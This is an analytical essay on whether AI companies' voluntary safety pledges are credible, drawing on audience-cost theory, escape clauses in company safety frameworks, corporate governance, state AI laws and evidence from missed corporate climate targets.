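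In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. To catch a breach, an outsider would need to see the company's test results and show that the company had misjudged them. The companies' promise to publish their safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025 was easier to check, because anyone could look at their websites.

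Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains a clear promise: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken that promise, and a journalist can prove it from the publication dates. But the promise doesn't cover how safe the models are. Anthropic could keep it by publishing a report on time, even if the report described a serious danger and explained why the benefits of releasing the model justified it.

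The White House accord of September 2026 started out vague and became more precise. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It set out four layers of controls and auditing but gave no dates that outsiders could have held the companies to. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the signatories endorsed internal controls on their models, a dedicated safety team, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The six companies already followed several of these practices.

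The dates came on 3 December, when officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

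The pledge to hire an auditor by December 31 is clear enough that outsiders could see a company break it, because a reporter can ask for the auditor's name. But an auditor who spends two days reading policy documents would satisfy the wording as well as one with full access to the models. The companies also pledge only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company whose committee never meets hasn't clearly broken its pledge.

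In all four cases, the promises that are easiest for outsiders to check are also fairly easy to keep. A hasty company can publish a document or hire an auditor almost as easily as a careful one can, so observers learn little about a company's caution from either step. Holding back a profitable model would distinguish the two, but the company itself judges whether its pledge requires that.

Companies may write vague pledges because there is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model is safe enough, and not necessarily to avoid blame. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A company that committed to an exact test score might later find that the score was meaningless, and would then have to either keep a useless safeguard or break its promise.

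### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and answered them for the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and for Apple, which joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). A company got a yes if its own public documents through the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

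The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had only five months to act. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
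| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The 17% average for securing them assumes that Palantir, a software company, scored zero, as Wang and colleagues state in their summary. But their detailed results give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. Either way, most companies scored zero.

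A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had guarded its weights, not that it had left them unguarded. They used only what companies had published about themselves, and public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that it doesn't disclose therefore gets the same zero as a company with none. A company may have a good reason not to disclose its security, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

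If a company misses a publication date it pledged to meet, its critics can show that it broke its word. A pledge to protect model weights is harder to check, because a company that shows no evidence of protecting them can say it does so in private, and outsiders cannot disprove this. Customers who punished the company for lack of evidence might be punishing one that had kept its promise.

People should be more suspicious of a company's silence when the company would lose little by speaking. Even a careful company might prefer to say little about how it secures its model weights. Silence about bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, is harder to explain, because nobody will apply for a reward they haven't heard of. Wang and colleagues make this point about the eight companies that scored zero on the bug bounty commitment.

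The companies come closest to a proven breach in public reporting. They had promised to publish safety evaluations as far as it was responsible to do so, but the researchers found published evaluations from only five of the 16. The other 11 could argue that publishing theirs would have been irresponsible.

A yes can also be misleading. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they got full credit for marking such content without doing anything. Companies also got credit for helpful steps even when they were doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse material.

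The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, some companies scored well because they had promised things they would have done anyway.

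Vague wording made the pledges hard to score, even for specialists. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random, with equal probability, would agree on about 50%, so the researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. A main reason for the disagreements was uncertainty about what the commitments meant and how they applied to each company. Customers who read one headline about a broken pledge are unlikely to judge it more reliably than the researchers did.

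In July 2024, for example, Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, even though the commitment covered them. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so loosely that a bounty programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply.

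Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state exactly what they will do and what evidence would prove it, such as a public report six months after making a commitment. This would make many breaches easier to prove, because a missing report is easy to notice. It would also make silence more damaging to companies, which might be one reason they haven't adopted the practice voluntarily.

### Escape clauses

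Even a clear promise may come with an escape clause, which lets the company that made it suspend or change it. OpenAI added one when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

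Anthropic has reserved a broader right to change its policy since the first version, in September 2023, which allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document," Anthropic writes in the version of July 2026, the ninth in less than three years. The company calls the goals in its published safety plan "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

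Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, some of its promises have also depended on its competitors. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model counts as highly capable if it passes a test of how far AI can automate AI research, and Anthropic revised that test in April and again in July.

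Read charitably, such clauses are honest. A safety pledge can become pointless if a rival releases a more dangerous model first, and a company that already knows it would then reconsider ought to say so. Anthropic argues that if the most careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. A company that promised to pause regardless might not believe in its own promise.

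On a suspicious reading, an escape clause removes the audience cost in advance, because a company that drops the safeguard can point to the clause and say it kept its word. A clause about rivals, like the excuse that a rival moved first, takes effect just when the company is most tempted to drop the safeguard.

The earlier example of a company pledge can show when each reading is right. In that example, an audience cost of 40 deterred even a careful company from pledging, because the promise earned goodwill worth only 12 and the cost of keeping it had a one-in-three chance of jumping from 5 to 30. For a hasty company, that cost was 30 from the start. Suppose the jump happens when a rival releases an untested model.

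The promise could also include a clause that suspends it if a rival releases an untested model. If everyone can see whether this has happened, the careful company's expected cost falls to about 3 (two-thirds of 5), so it makes a promise it would otherwise not have made. The hasty company's expected cost falls only to 20 (two-thirds of 30), so it doesn't make the promise, and observers can still trust the promise when they see it.

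But if companies decide for themselves whether the condition is met, the hasty company makes the promise, gains goodwill worth 12, then announces that a rival has behaved badly and skips the test. It faces no penalty unless somebody can show that the announcement was false.

Even a clause that everyone can check raises the audience cost needed to deter the hasty company from making a promise it means to break. The threshold rises from 12 to 18 because, with the clause, the penalty applies only two-thirds of the time.

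OpenAI's clause falls between the two cases. Everyone can see when a rival releases a model, but OpenAI decides whether the model is high-risk and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so other researchers would at least have a claim to dispute. Anthropic's condition is much harder to check because it concerns what Anthropic believes about models its rivals may not have released. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement.

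Both companies have promised to tell the public when they change their rules. If a company promises to run a test but can revise its rules as long as it announces the change, it has in effect promised to run the test or admit that it has stopped. This is weaker than a promise to run the test, but outsiders can check it more easily, and a company that changed its rules in secret would have no excuse if someone found out. How much the promise restrains a company depends partly on how far ahead it announces changes. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could lower a standard and release a model under the new one on the same day.

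### When a chief executive changes his mind

Testimony is a harder case, because witnesses often talk about what the government should do, not what their companies will do. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release of AI models" above some level of capability. He also recommended creating an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic, because he couldn't recall large companies asking Congress to regulate them.

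Two years later, in May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how much it would harm America's position in the AI race to adopt heavy-handed, European-style regulation that required companies to get prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous.

Altman's position had very likely changed between the two answers, though they don't flatly contradict each other. Cruz had described a burdensome system, and someone could oppose that while supporting a light licensing scheme. But Altman had proposed licensing the *release* of powerful models, which is a kind of approval before release.

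He hadn't made a promise about OpenAI's conduct, so he didn't break one. OpenAI can't issue itself a government licence, and Congress never created the agency he had described. A person who recommends a law can also reasonably change their mind after learning that it would work badly. Treating every change of opinion as a broken promise gives executives a reason never to recommend anything, or to stick to recommendations they no longer believe in.

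Altman's first answer may still have earned OpenAI goodwill, as Durbin's reaction suggests. Some listeners probably inferred that the company would support a licensing bill, or at least not oppose one. If they were wrong, they may reasonably feel misled, even though he made no commitment in the transcript.

The audience cost of Altman's inconsistency is any extra disapproval he would face compared with a chief executive who gave the same answer in 2025 but had opposed licensing all along. It could be large, since people seem to dislike inconsistent politicians in general, or close to zero if listeners accept that the technology and the competition had changed. An inexpensive survey could test this by showing some respondents only the 2025 answer and others both answers.

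Altman also made a statement in 2023 that was closer to a pledge, because it concerned his own company and came with a time limit. He told the senators that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he was describing a plan, and nobody outside OpenAI could see what it was training. A witness can face prosecution for lying to Congress, but not for abandoning a plan he sincerely described.

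An executive could turn a policy position into a pledge by saying what the company would do about it. The executive might promise that the company will endorse any bill with certain provisions, or that it won't pay for lobbying against such a bill. Reporters could compare the promise with the company's public letters and lobbying disclosures.

### Assurances that nobody wrote down

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its best version beat competing models on most of the common tests. Some people who worry about AI risk were dismayed, because they thought the company had promised not to push the frontier of what AI could do. Others thought it had never made such a promise.

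The written evidence of a pledge was thin. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That was a reason for a publishing policy, and a company that doesn't wish to speed up AI progress can still do it in pursuit of another goal.

The evidence from conversations was stronger than the written evidence. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, and the writer Gwern Branwen each reportedly got the impression from talking with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would hold back from advancing the frontier. Other people said that Anthropic employees had told them much the same.

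Anthropic's defenders argued that its critics were treating a loose statement of intent as a firm promise. People who fear a race between AI companies badly want one of them to be responsible, so they may hear a promise when the speaker meant only to describe his current thinking. On this view, responding angrily to every abandoned intention would teach companies to say less about their plans.

The critics replied that one person might have misheard, but several people had reached the same understanding over several years, from conversations with different employees. They added that the misunderstanding, if it was one, helped Anthropic, which wanted to recruit and raise money from people who cared about safety. They thought Anthropic should have corrected it or explained why circumstances had changed.

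The critics are probably right that listeners had some basis for their belief. It is much less clear that Anthropic broke a promise, because nobody could show exactly what it had promised. If it promised never to release a model better than the best one available, Claude 3 might well have broken that promise, and test results would make this reasonably easy to check. A promise not to speed up progress overall would be nearly impossible to check. GPT-4 had been available for a year when Claude 3 came out, so Anthropic could argue that a somewhat better model made little difference to the pace of progress.

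Private assurances can thus earn a company a lot of goodwill while leaving very little for anyone to enforce. Investors and recruits who hear them may give money or years of work in return, but the public has no text to compare with what the company does. An investor who considers an assurance important could ask the company to publish it, with a definition of the frontier and a procedure for announcing any change. If the company refuses, the investor should probably treat the assurance as cheap talk.

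## Who can punish an AI company, and whom its pledge is meant to convince

Unlike a president, the chief executive of an AI company doesn't have to face voters after breaking a pledge, so someone else would have to punish him. Dictators are in a similar position, and research on them helps to identify who that might be.

### Leaders without voters

Jessica Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most dictators can face audience costs, because they depend on a small group of powerful people to stay in office. Their threats are credible if the group is able and willing to act together against the leader, its members think backing down from a threat is worse than never making one, and foreigners can see that the leader could lose his job.

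Ministers find it hard to act together against a dictator. One who moves alone may end up in prison, so each waits until he knows that enough of the others will join him. A dictator who controls the secret police can stop ministers from learning whether they have that support, and one who fills the senior posts with relatives and protégés can make sure that they would lose their jobs if he lost his. Nikita Khrushchev could do neither. The Soviet secret police did not answer to him alone, so he did not learn of the plot against him in 1964, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs after they removed him.

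Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a country's threats are credible, the countries it challenges should respond with force less often. After allowing for military strength, distance and several other factors, she estimated that democracies and single-party states each faced a military response about 27% of the time. The figure was 48% for dictators with nobody to answer to and 44% for new democracies, where foreigners had not yet seen whether anyone would follow the constitution. The estimate for new democracies is less certain. Some of these disputes began with the use of force rather than a threat, so the results are only indirect evidence about broken promises.

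A chief executive can't imprison critics inside the company, but he may control their promotions, and their shares may be worth much less without him. By Weeks's reasoning, a few directors could matter more than a million angry customers if the directors can dismiss him and everyone knows they can. Insiders also notice more than outsiders do. Weeks points out that a leader can hardly hide a retreat from his own colleagues, even in a country with no free press. Similarly, an AI company's engineers will usually know whether it ran a promised test.

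Five groups could punish an AI company or its chief executive.

| Who | What they can do | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cancel, or demand stricter contracts | They rarely see a breach, and other models may be worse |
| Investors | Sell shares, withhold money, vote against directors | The breach may raise profits, and founders may hold most of the votes |
| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors may side with him |
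| Staff | Resign or speak out | Their shares lose value if the company suffers |
| Officials | Cancel contracts, investigate, fine, pass laws | They may want the company to drop the pledge |

### What customers would reward

Many Americans say they would reward caution. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% of 1,000 adults surveyed online in August 2026 supported pausing or slowing AI development so that companies could evaluate each model more carefully. Of the respondents, 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies, though fewer than one in five said it would do so by a lot. Support for a pause was higher (78%) among daily AI users, who are presumably more likely to be paying customers.

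The survey didn't ask about broken pledges. Someone who would trust a company more for pausing may not think less of a company that broke a promise to pause than of one that never made the promise. Some people have also already made up their minds, as in Chaudoin's experiment on trade. Among respondents who said a pause wouldn't change their trust, 43% said this was because they would distrust AI anyway.

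The answers suggest that a company that broke a pledge and blamed a Chinese rival might find its best customers sympathetic. Among daily users, 46% said more competition from Chinese models during a pause would be a major problem. Of all respondents, 40% said the same about the United States losing its technological or military dominance.

Customers also have no agreed monitor to tell them when a company has broken its word. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, only 23% chose the most popular answer, a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. A coalition of AI industry leaders was preferred by 18%, and 20% weren't sure.

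There is better evidence that customers punish AI companies for weak products. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this slow by the company's standards and attributes it largely to a period when its models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, customers react to a model's quality within months, so any pledge that delays a better model is expensive to keep.

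### Investors and their votes

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The new shareholders might punish the company, but they will have little power to remove its directors or managers. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors and can remove them. Anthropic warns that this structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

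Investors could instead refuse to provide more money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so it could go without new investment for a while. But he estimates that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will probably have to keep investors happy in the long run. Investors could also sell their shares, which would hurt founders and staff by lowering the share price.

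It is less clear that investors would want to do any of this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that shareholders will press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, which could increasingly conflict with its safety commitments. An investor who expects a skipped test to raise profits has no financial reason to punish the company, unless he thinks customers or officials will. The closest measured comparison is with companies that missed their climate targets.

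Shareholders have a legal remedy that customers lack. The State of AI argues that, for years, talking about the dangers of AI did Anthropic very little harm and helped distinguish it from competitors. In a prospectus, the company is legally liable for such statements to people deciding whether to buy its shares. But this liability is for misleading investors, and a company can reduce it by warning them. Anthropic told investors that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. An investor who read that would have difficulty claiming later that he had relied on safety keeping pace.

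### Officials who object to the pledge

Officials have the strongest tools for punishing a company, but they may use them against one that keeps its word. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

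Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Audience-cost theory is about the reputational damage from breaking a commitment, but here the company warned of damage from keeping one.

This kind of pressure raises the audience cost needed to make a company keep its pledge. In the earlier example, a careful company kept its pledge at a cost of 5 because breaking it would have cost 15. If officials impose a further cost of 20 on companies that keep the pledge, keeping it costs 25, and the same company breaks it.

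On the other hand, a restriction that a company has already lost its government customers over is more believable than an untested one. Anthropic may have expected gratitude from staff and private customers to make up for some of the loss, so its refusal doesn't prove that it would accept any loss, however large. But a company that had adopted the limits only for show would probably have dropped them when the president intervened.

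### Whether anyone can dismiss the chief executive

Voters who remove a president punish the person who made the threat, but customers who leave an AI company punish its shareholders and may barely hurt the executive who broke the pledge. If breaking a pledge earns a company $1.2 billion and costs it $1.5 billion in lost business, the company is $300 million worse off, but an executive who owns 1% of it loses only $3 million. He might break the pledge anyway if being first to release a model is worth more than that to his career, though the prospect of dismissal could easily change his mind.

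The damage can also spread from the leader to the company. As Nolan notes, Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. Shareholders could therefore lose money over a promise he made in an interview, even if they never heard about it.

OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who ran it. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

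Nobody has shown that a broken pledge caused Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors. It found that concerns about product safety or the company's statements to investors and customers had not prompted the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She had also co-written CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman reportedly tried to push her off the board over it.

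OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The staff overcame the coordination problem that Weeks's ministers face, because each of them could see that hundreds of others had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but they acted together to protect the leader. Many of them owned shares that they expected to sell soon, in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. Weeks thinks a dictator is safer when his ministers' fortunes depend on his, as the staff's did on Altman's.

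The directors also explained very little. If they could have pointed to a published promise that Altman had clearly broken, more of the staff might have supported them, or at least hesitated before signing. A clear pledge could help insiders act together by giving them the same reason at the same time.

Anthropic's trustees are better placed in one respect, because they wouldn't lose money by installing directors willing to dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The founders include Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and employees who own shares have much the same reasons to avoid a crisis as OpenAI's employees did.

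The Trust has no public record of removing a director against the founders' wishes, so outsiders can only guess what would happen if it tried, as they had to with OpenAI's board before November 2023. Weeks's results for new democracies suggest that untested rules add little to a leader's credibility.

### What state laws add

A fine differs from an audience cost because officials can impose it even if no customer or employee cares about the breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to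 $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, so large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish and avoid materially false statements about them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

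The laws may do more by making breaches easier to detect than by imposing fines. In the earlier example, an audience cost of 15 deterred a hasty company only if the chance of detection was above 80%. A court judgment would be much harder for a company to explain away than a critic's accusation. SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and these employees are among the people most likely to know about them.

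A company can still avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish a material change and explain why it made it. If it weakens a safeguard in this way and follows the new version, it has generally complied with the law. Only an audience can then punish it for going back on the old version.

Some promises may fall outside the legal duty. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise appears only in the policy, breaking it may not violate the duty to comply with the framework, though a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still be illegal. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that a prosecutor can enforce.

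### What rivals, governments and the public want to know

A pledge may have several observers, each with a different decision to make. A rival wants to know whether it can delay its own model without falling behind. A government wants to know whether it can rely on the company to handle a danger instead of passing a law. Members of the public may only want to know whether to trust the product.

A pledge that satisfies one audience may not convince another. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever other companies do, but will carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry joins in. A rival might welcome that as an offer to slow down together, but someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down even if others didn't would find no commitment to do so.

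*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests judging a signal by how easily a developer could send it without doing what it is supposed to represent. By that test, a company's handling of a finished model should count for more than its promises about the next one. CSET examined signals of both kinds in a case study of how companies released large language models. In March 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's system card, a long document about the model's dangers and testing. CSET thought that researchers found the card useful but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. ChatGPT's release four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors, which overshadowed the card.

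Anthropic held back its model Claude until another company released a similarly capable one. CSET took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. CSET classed the revenue lost by waiting as an installment cost, which a company pays over time and cannot recover.

CSET had listed public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, but the signal that impressed it here was that Anthropic was already giving up sales, which involved no penalty for breaking a promise. Such a signal is weak because a company can stop sending it at any time, as Anthropic arguably did a year later with Claude 3.

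Observers can also misread a costly signal. CSET warns that companies and governments may think differently about its costs, and that officials who don't know enough about the technology may misinterpret it. CSET also notes that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, so a company may have good reasons not to explain itself fully.

### When the prize is very large

An audience cost that deters a company from breaking its pledge in ordinary decisions may be far too small if the company expects enormous gains from breaking it. Patell and Guest examine an extreme case of this problem, in which the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

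They call one difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe when a country makes its promise may be trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. A president may be sincere, but adversaries can't be sure what his successor will want, or what he will want himself once nobody can stop him.

Spending money up front doesn't solve this. In Fearon's models, a resolved leader can spend more than an unresolved one is willing to match. But Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from reassuring its adversaries, because reassurance gives it time to build the advantage it intends to use. It will therefore match whatever the restrained state spends. The same could be true of a reckless AI company that expects to dominate the market if regulators leave it alone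 for another year. Heavy spending on safety testing would then be weaker evidence of a company's intentions than it appears.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about adversaries who are uncertain whether AI can ever give one country such an advantage, or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in such an adversary's confidence might be enough to dissuade it from attacking first. But uncertainty only helps to reassure the adversary. If the advantage does materialise, the country that holds it will face the full temptation to break its promise.

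Unlike states, companies are subject to a government. Even a company far ahead of its rivals needs chips, electricity and customers, and legislators can raise the fines if the stakes grow. That makes it easier to design an adequate penalty for a company than for a state, at least while the government is willing to impose one.

The power shift problem still applies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Suppose a company in this position would be worth $1 trillion if it won the race and almost nothing if it lost. If keeping a safety pledge lowered its chance of winning from 50% to 45%, the pledge would cost it $50 billion on average, or about nine months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. An audience cost would have to be larger than that to make the company keep its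 pledge.

A company's intentions can change too, when its chief executive leaves or its investors become impatient. A pledge that depends on the founders' good character may not last after they leave.

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put assets in escrow with a third party, getting them back if it kept its promise and forfeiting them if it didn't. A company could do the same, much as Schelling's house buyer bet against himself, and the penalty would no longer depend on anybody being angry. But the company would have to hand over more than $50 billion to outweigh the temptation in the last example, and the third party would need a reliable way to tell whether the company had broken its promise.

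## What companies paid for missing climate targets

Only a few dozen AI companies have made public safety pledges, too few to measure the usual consequences of breaking one. Corporate climate targets offer a much larger sample. Like most safety pledges, they are public and voluntary, and companies usually can't be fined for missing them. They also come with a number and a date, so outsiders can check them. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1,000 large listed American companies with emission targets by 2024. Nearly 700 had promised to reach net zero, which means cutting emissions and offsetting whatever remains.

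### The targets that fell due in 2020

Many early targets ended in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Jiang, Kim and Lu, examines what happened to those targets at 1,041 companies in the records of CDP, a nonprofit that surveys companies about their emissions. The targets ran for more than three years, and the average target was a cut of about 24%.

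The researchers counted a company as having failed if it was still reporting on its target in 2021 and had not met it. If it stopped reporting on an unmet target before 2021, they classed the target as having disappeared.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received news coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

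Most of the failures are probably in the bottom row, among the 320 companies whose targets disappeared. Some of these companies had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But where the target was a fixed quantity of emissions, the result can be calculated from the company's own figures, and 63% would have missed. If that rate holds for all 320, about 200 more companies missed their targets, and the failure rate was around 28%, not 8.5%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

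Jiang and colleagues then looked for signs of punishment. They checked share prices and trading volumes around the dates the results came out, the tone of environmental news about each company, its environmental scores from two rating agencies, and the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. Companies that missed their targets did not do significantly worse on any of these measures than companies that met them.

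An audience cost is defined by comparing a company that missed its target with one that had the same emissions but no target. The comparison here is instead between companies that missed their targets and companies that met them. The difference in reactions should include any dislike of the higher emissions as well as any dislike of the broken promise, so a large audience cost should have been visible in it.

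A small penalty might not have shown up, because there were only 88 failures, and the data on shareholder proposals cover only American companies, 16 of which missed their targets. The researchers tested other explanations, such as that investors had already reacted to slow progress, or that they forgave companies for aiming high. Neither explained the result, although one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed *unambitious* targets.

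### Who got caught

FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan were the only companies whose missed targets made the news. All three were among the 16 companies, out of 88, that admitted the failure in their sustainability reports in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Roughly one in five of those 16 got bad press, and none of the other 72 did.

The press coverage may have lowered both companies' share prices. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2% relative to what the market's movements would predict. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are a small sample, and many other things can move a share price in two weeks. Still, if bad press takes 5% off a company's value and reaches one in five companies that admit missing a target, then admitting it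 costs a company about 1% of its value on average, compared with nothing for staying silent.

Lu told Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, that punishing the more transparent companies also wastes a chance to learn. A company that explains why it missed a target may point to a missing law or technology that other companies need too.

Companies can also disclose a change to a target where few people will notice it, and still truthfully say that they told the public. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) collects examples for the Net Zero Tracker, a database of climate commitments. Shell dropped a 2035 target in small print on page 49 of a report. UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 on page 44 of a report and said it had "replaced" it. Wells Fargo used a dropdown menu on its website to announce that it had discontinued some of its targets.

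Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price achieved their targets less often than companies elsewhere, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by quietly dropping a target than by missing it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may report successes they didn't have.

### The reward for announcing a target

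Announcing a target did bring benefits. Environmental scores from both rating agencies rose afterwards, and the long-term tone of environmental news about the company improved. The researchers found news coverage of 89 companies' announcements but of only 51 companies' results.

Consumers seem to reward climate pledges too. Klement's *Would you pay up for climate pledges?* describes experiments by Vittoria Battocletti and colleagues in which people read about a smart watch that came with a climate pledge. Klement concludes that companies benefit from making such pledges.

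Some companies apparently use targets to repair their image. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera (2024), in *Greening Criminal Records*, followed 771 American companies and found that they adopted 24% more emission targets after becoming involved in a financial crime scandal. The increase came from less ambitious targets, mostly ones for emissions relative to output, which a company can meet while its total emissions grow. In an accompanying experiment, 1,752 Americans read about a fictitious company. Those who learned of a corruption scandal rated its environmental record about 27% lower, although the story did not mention the environment. Reading that the company had set an emission target partly reversed this drop.

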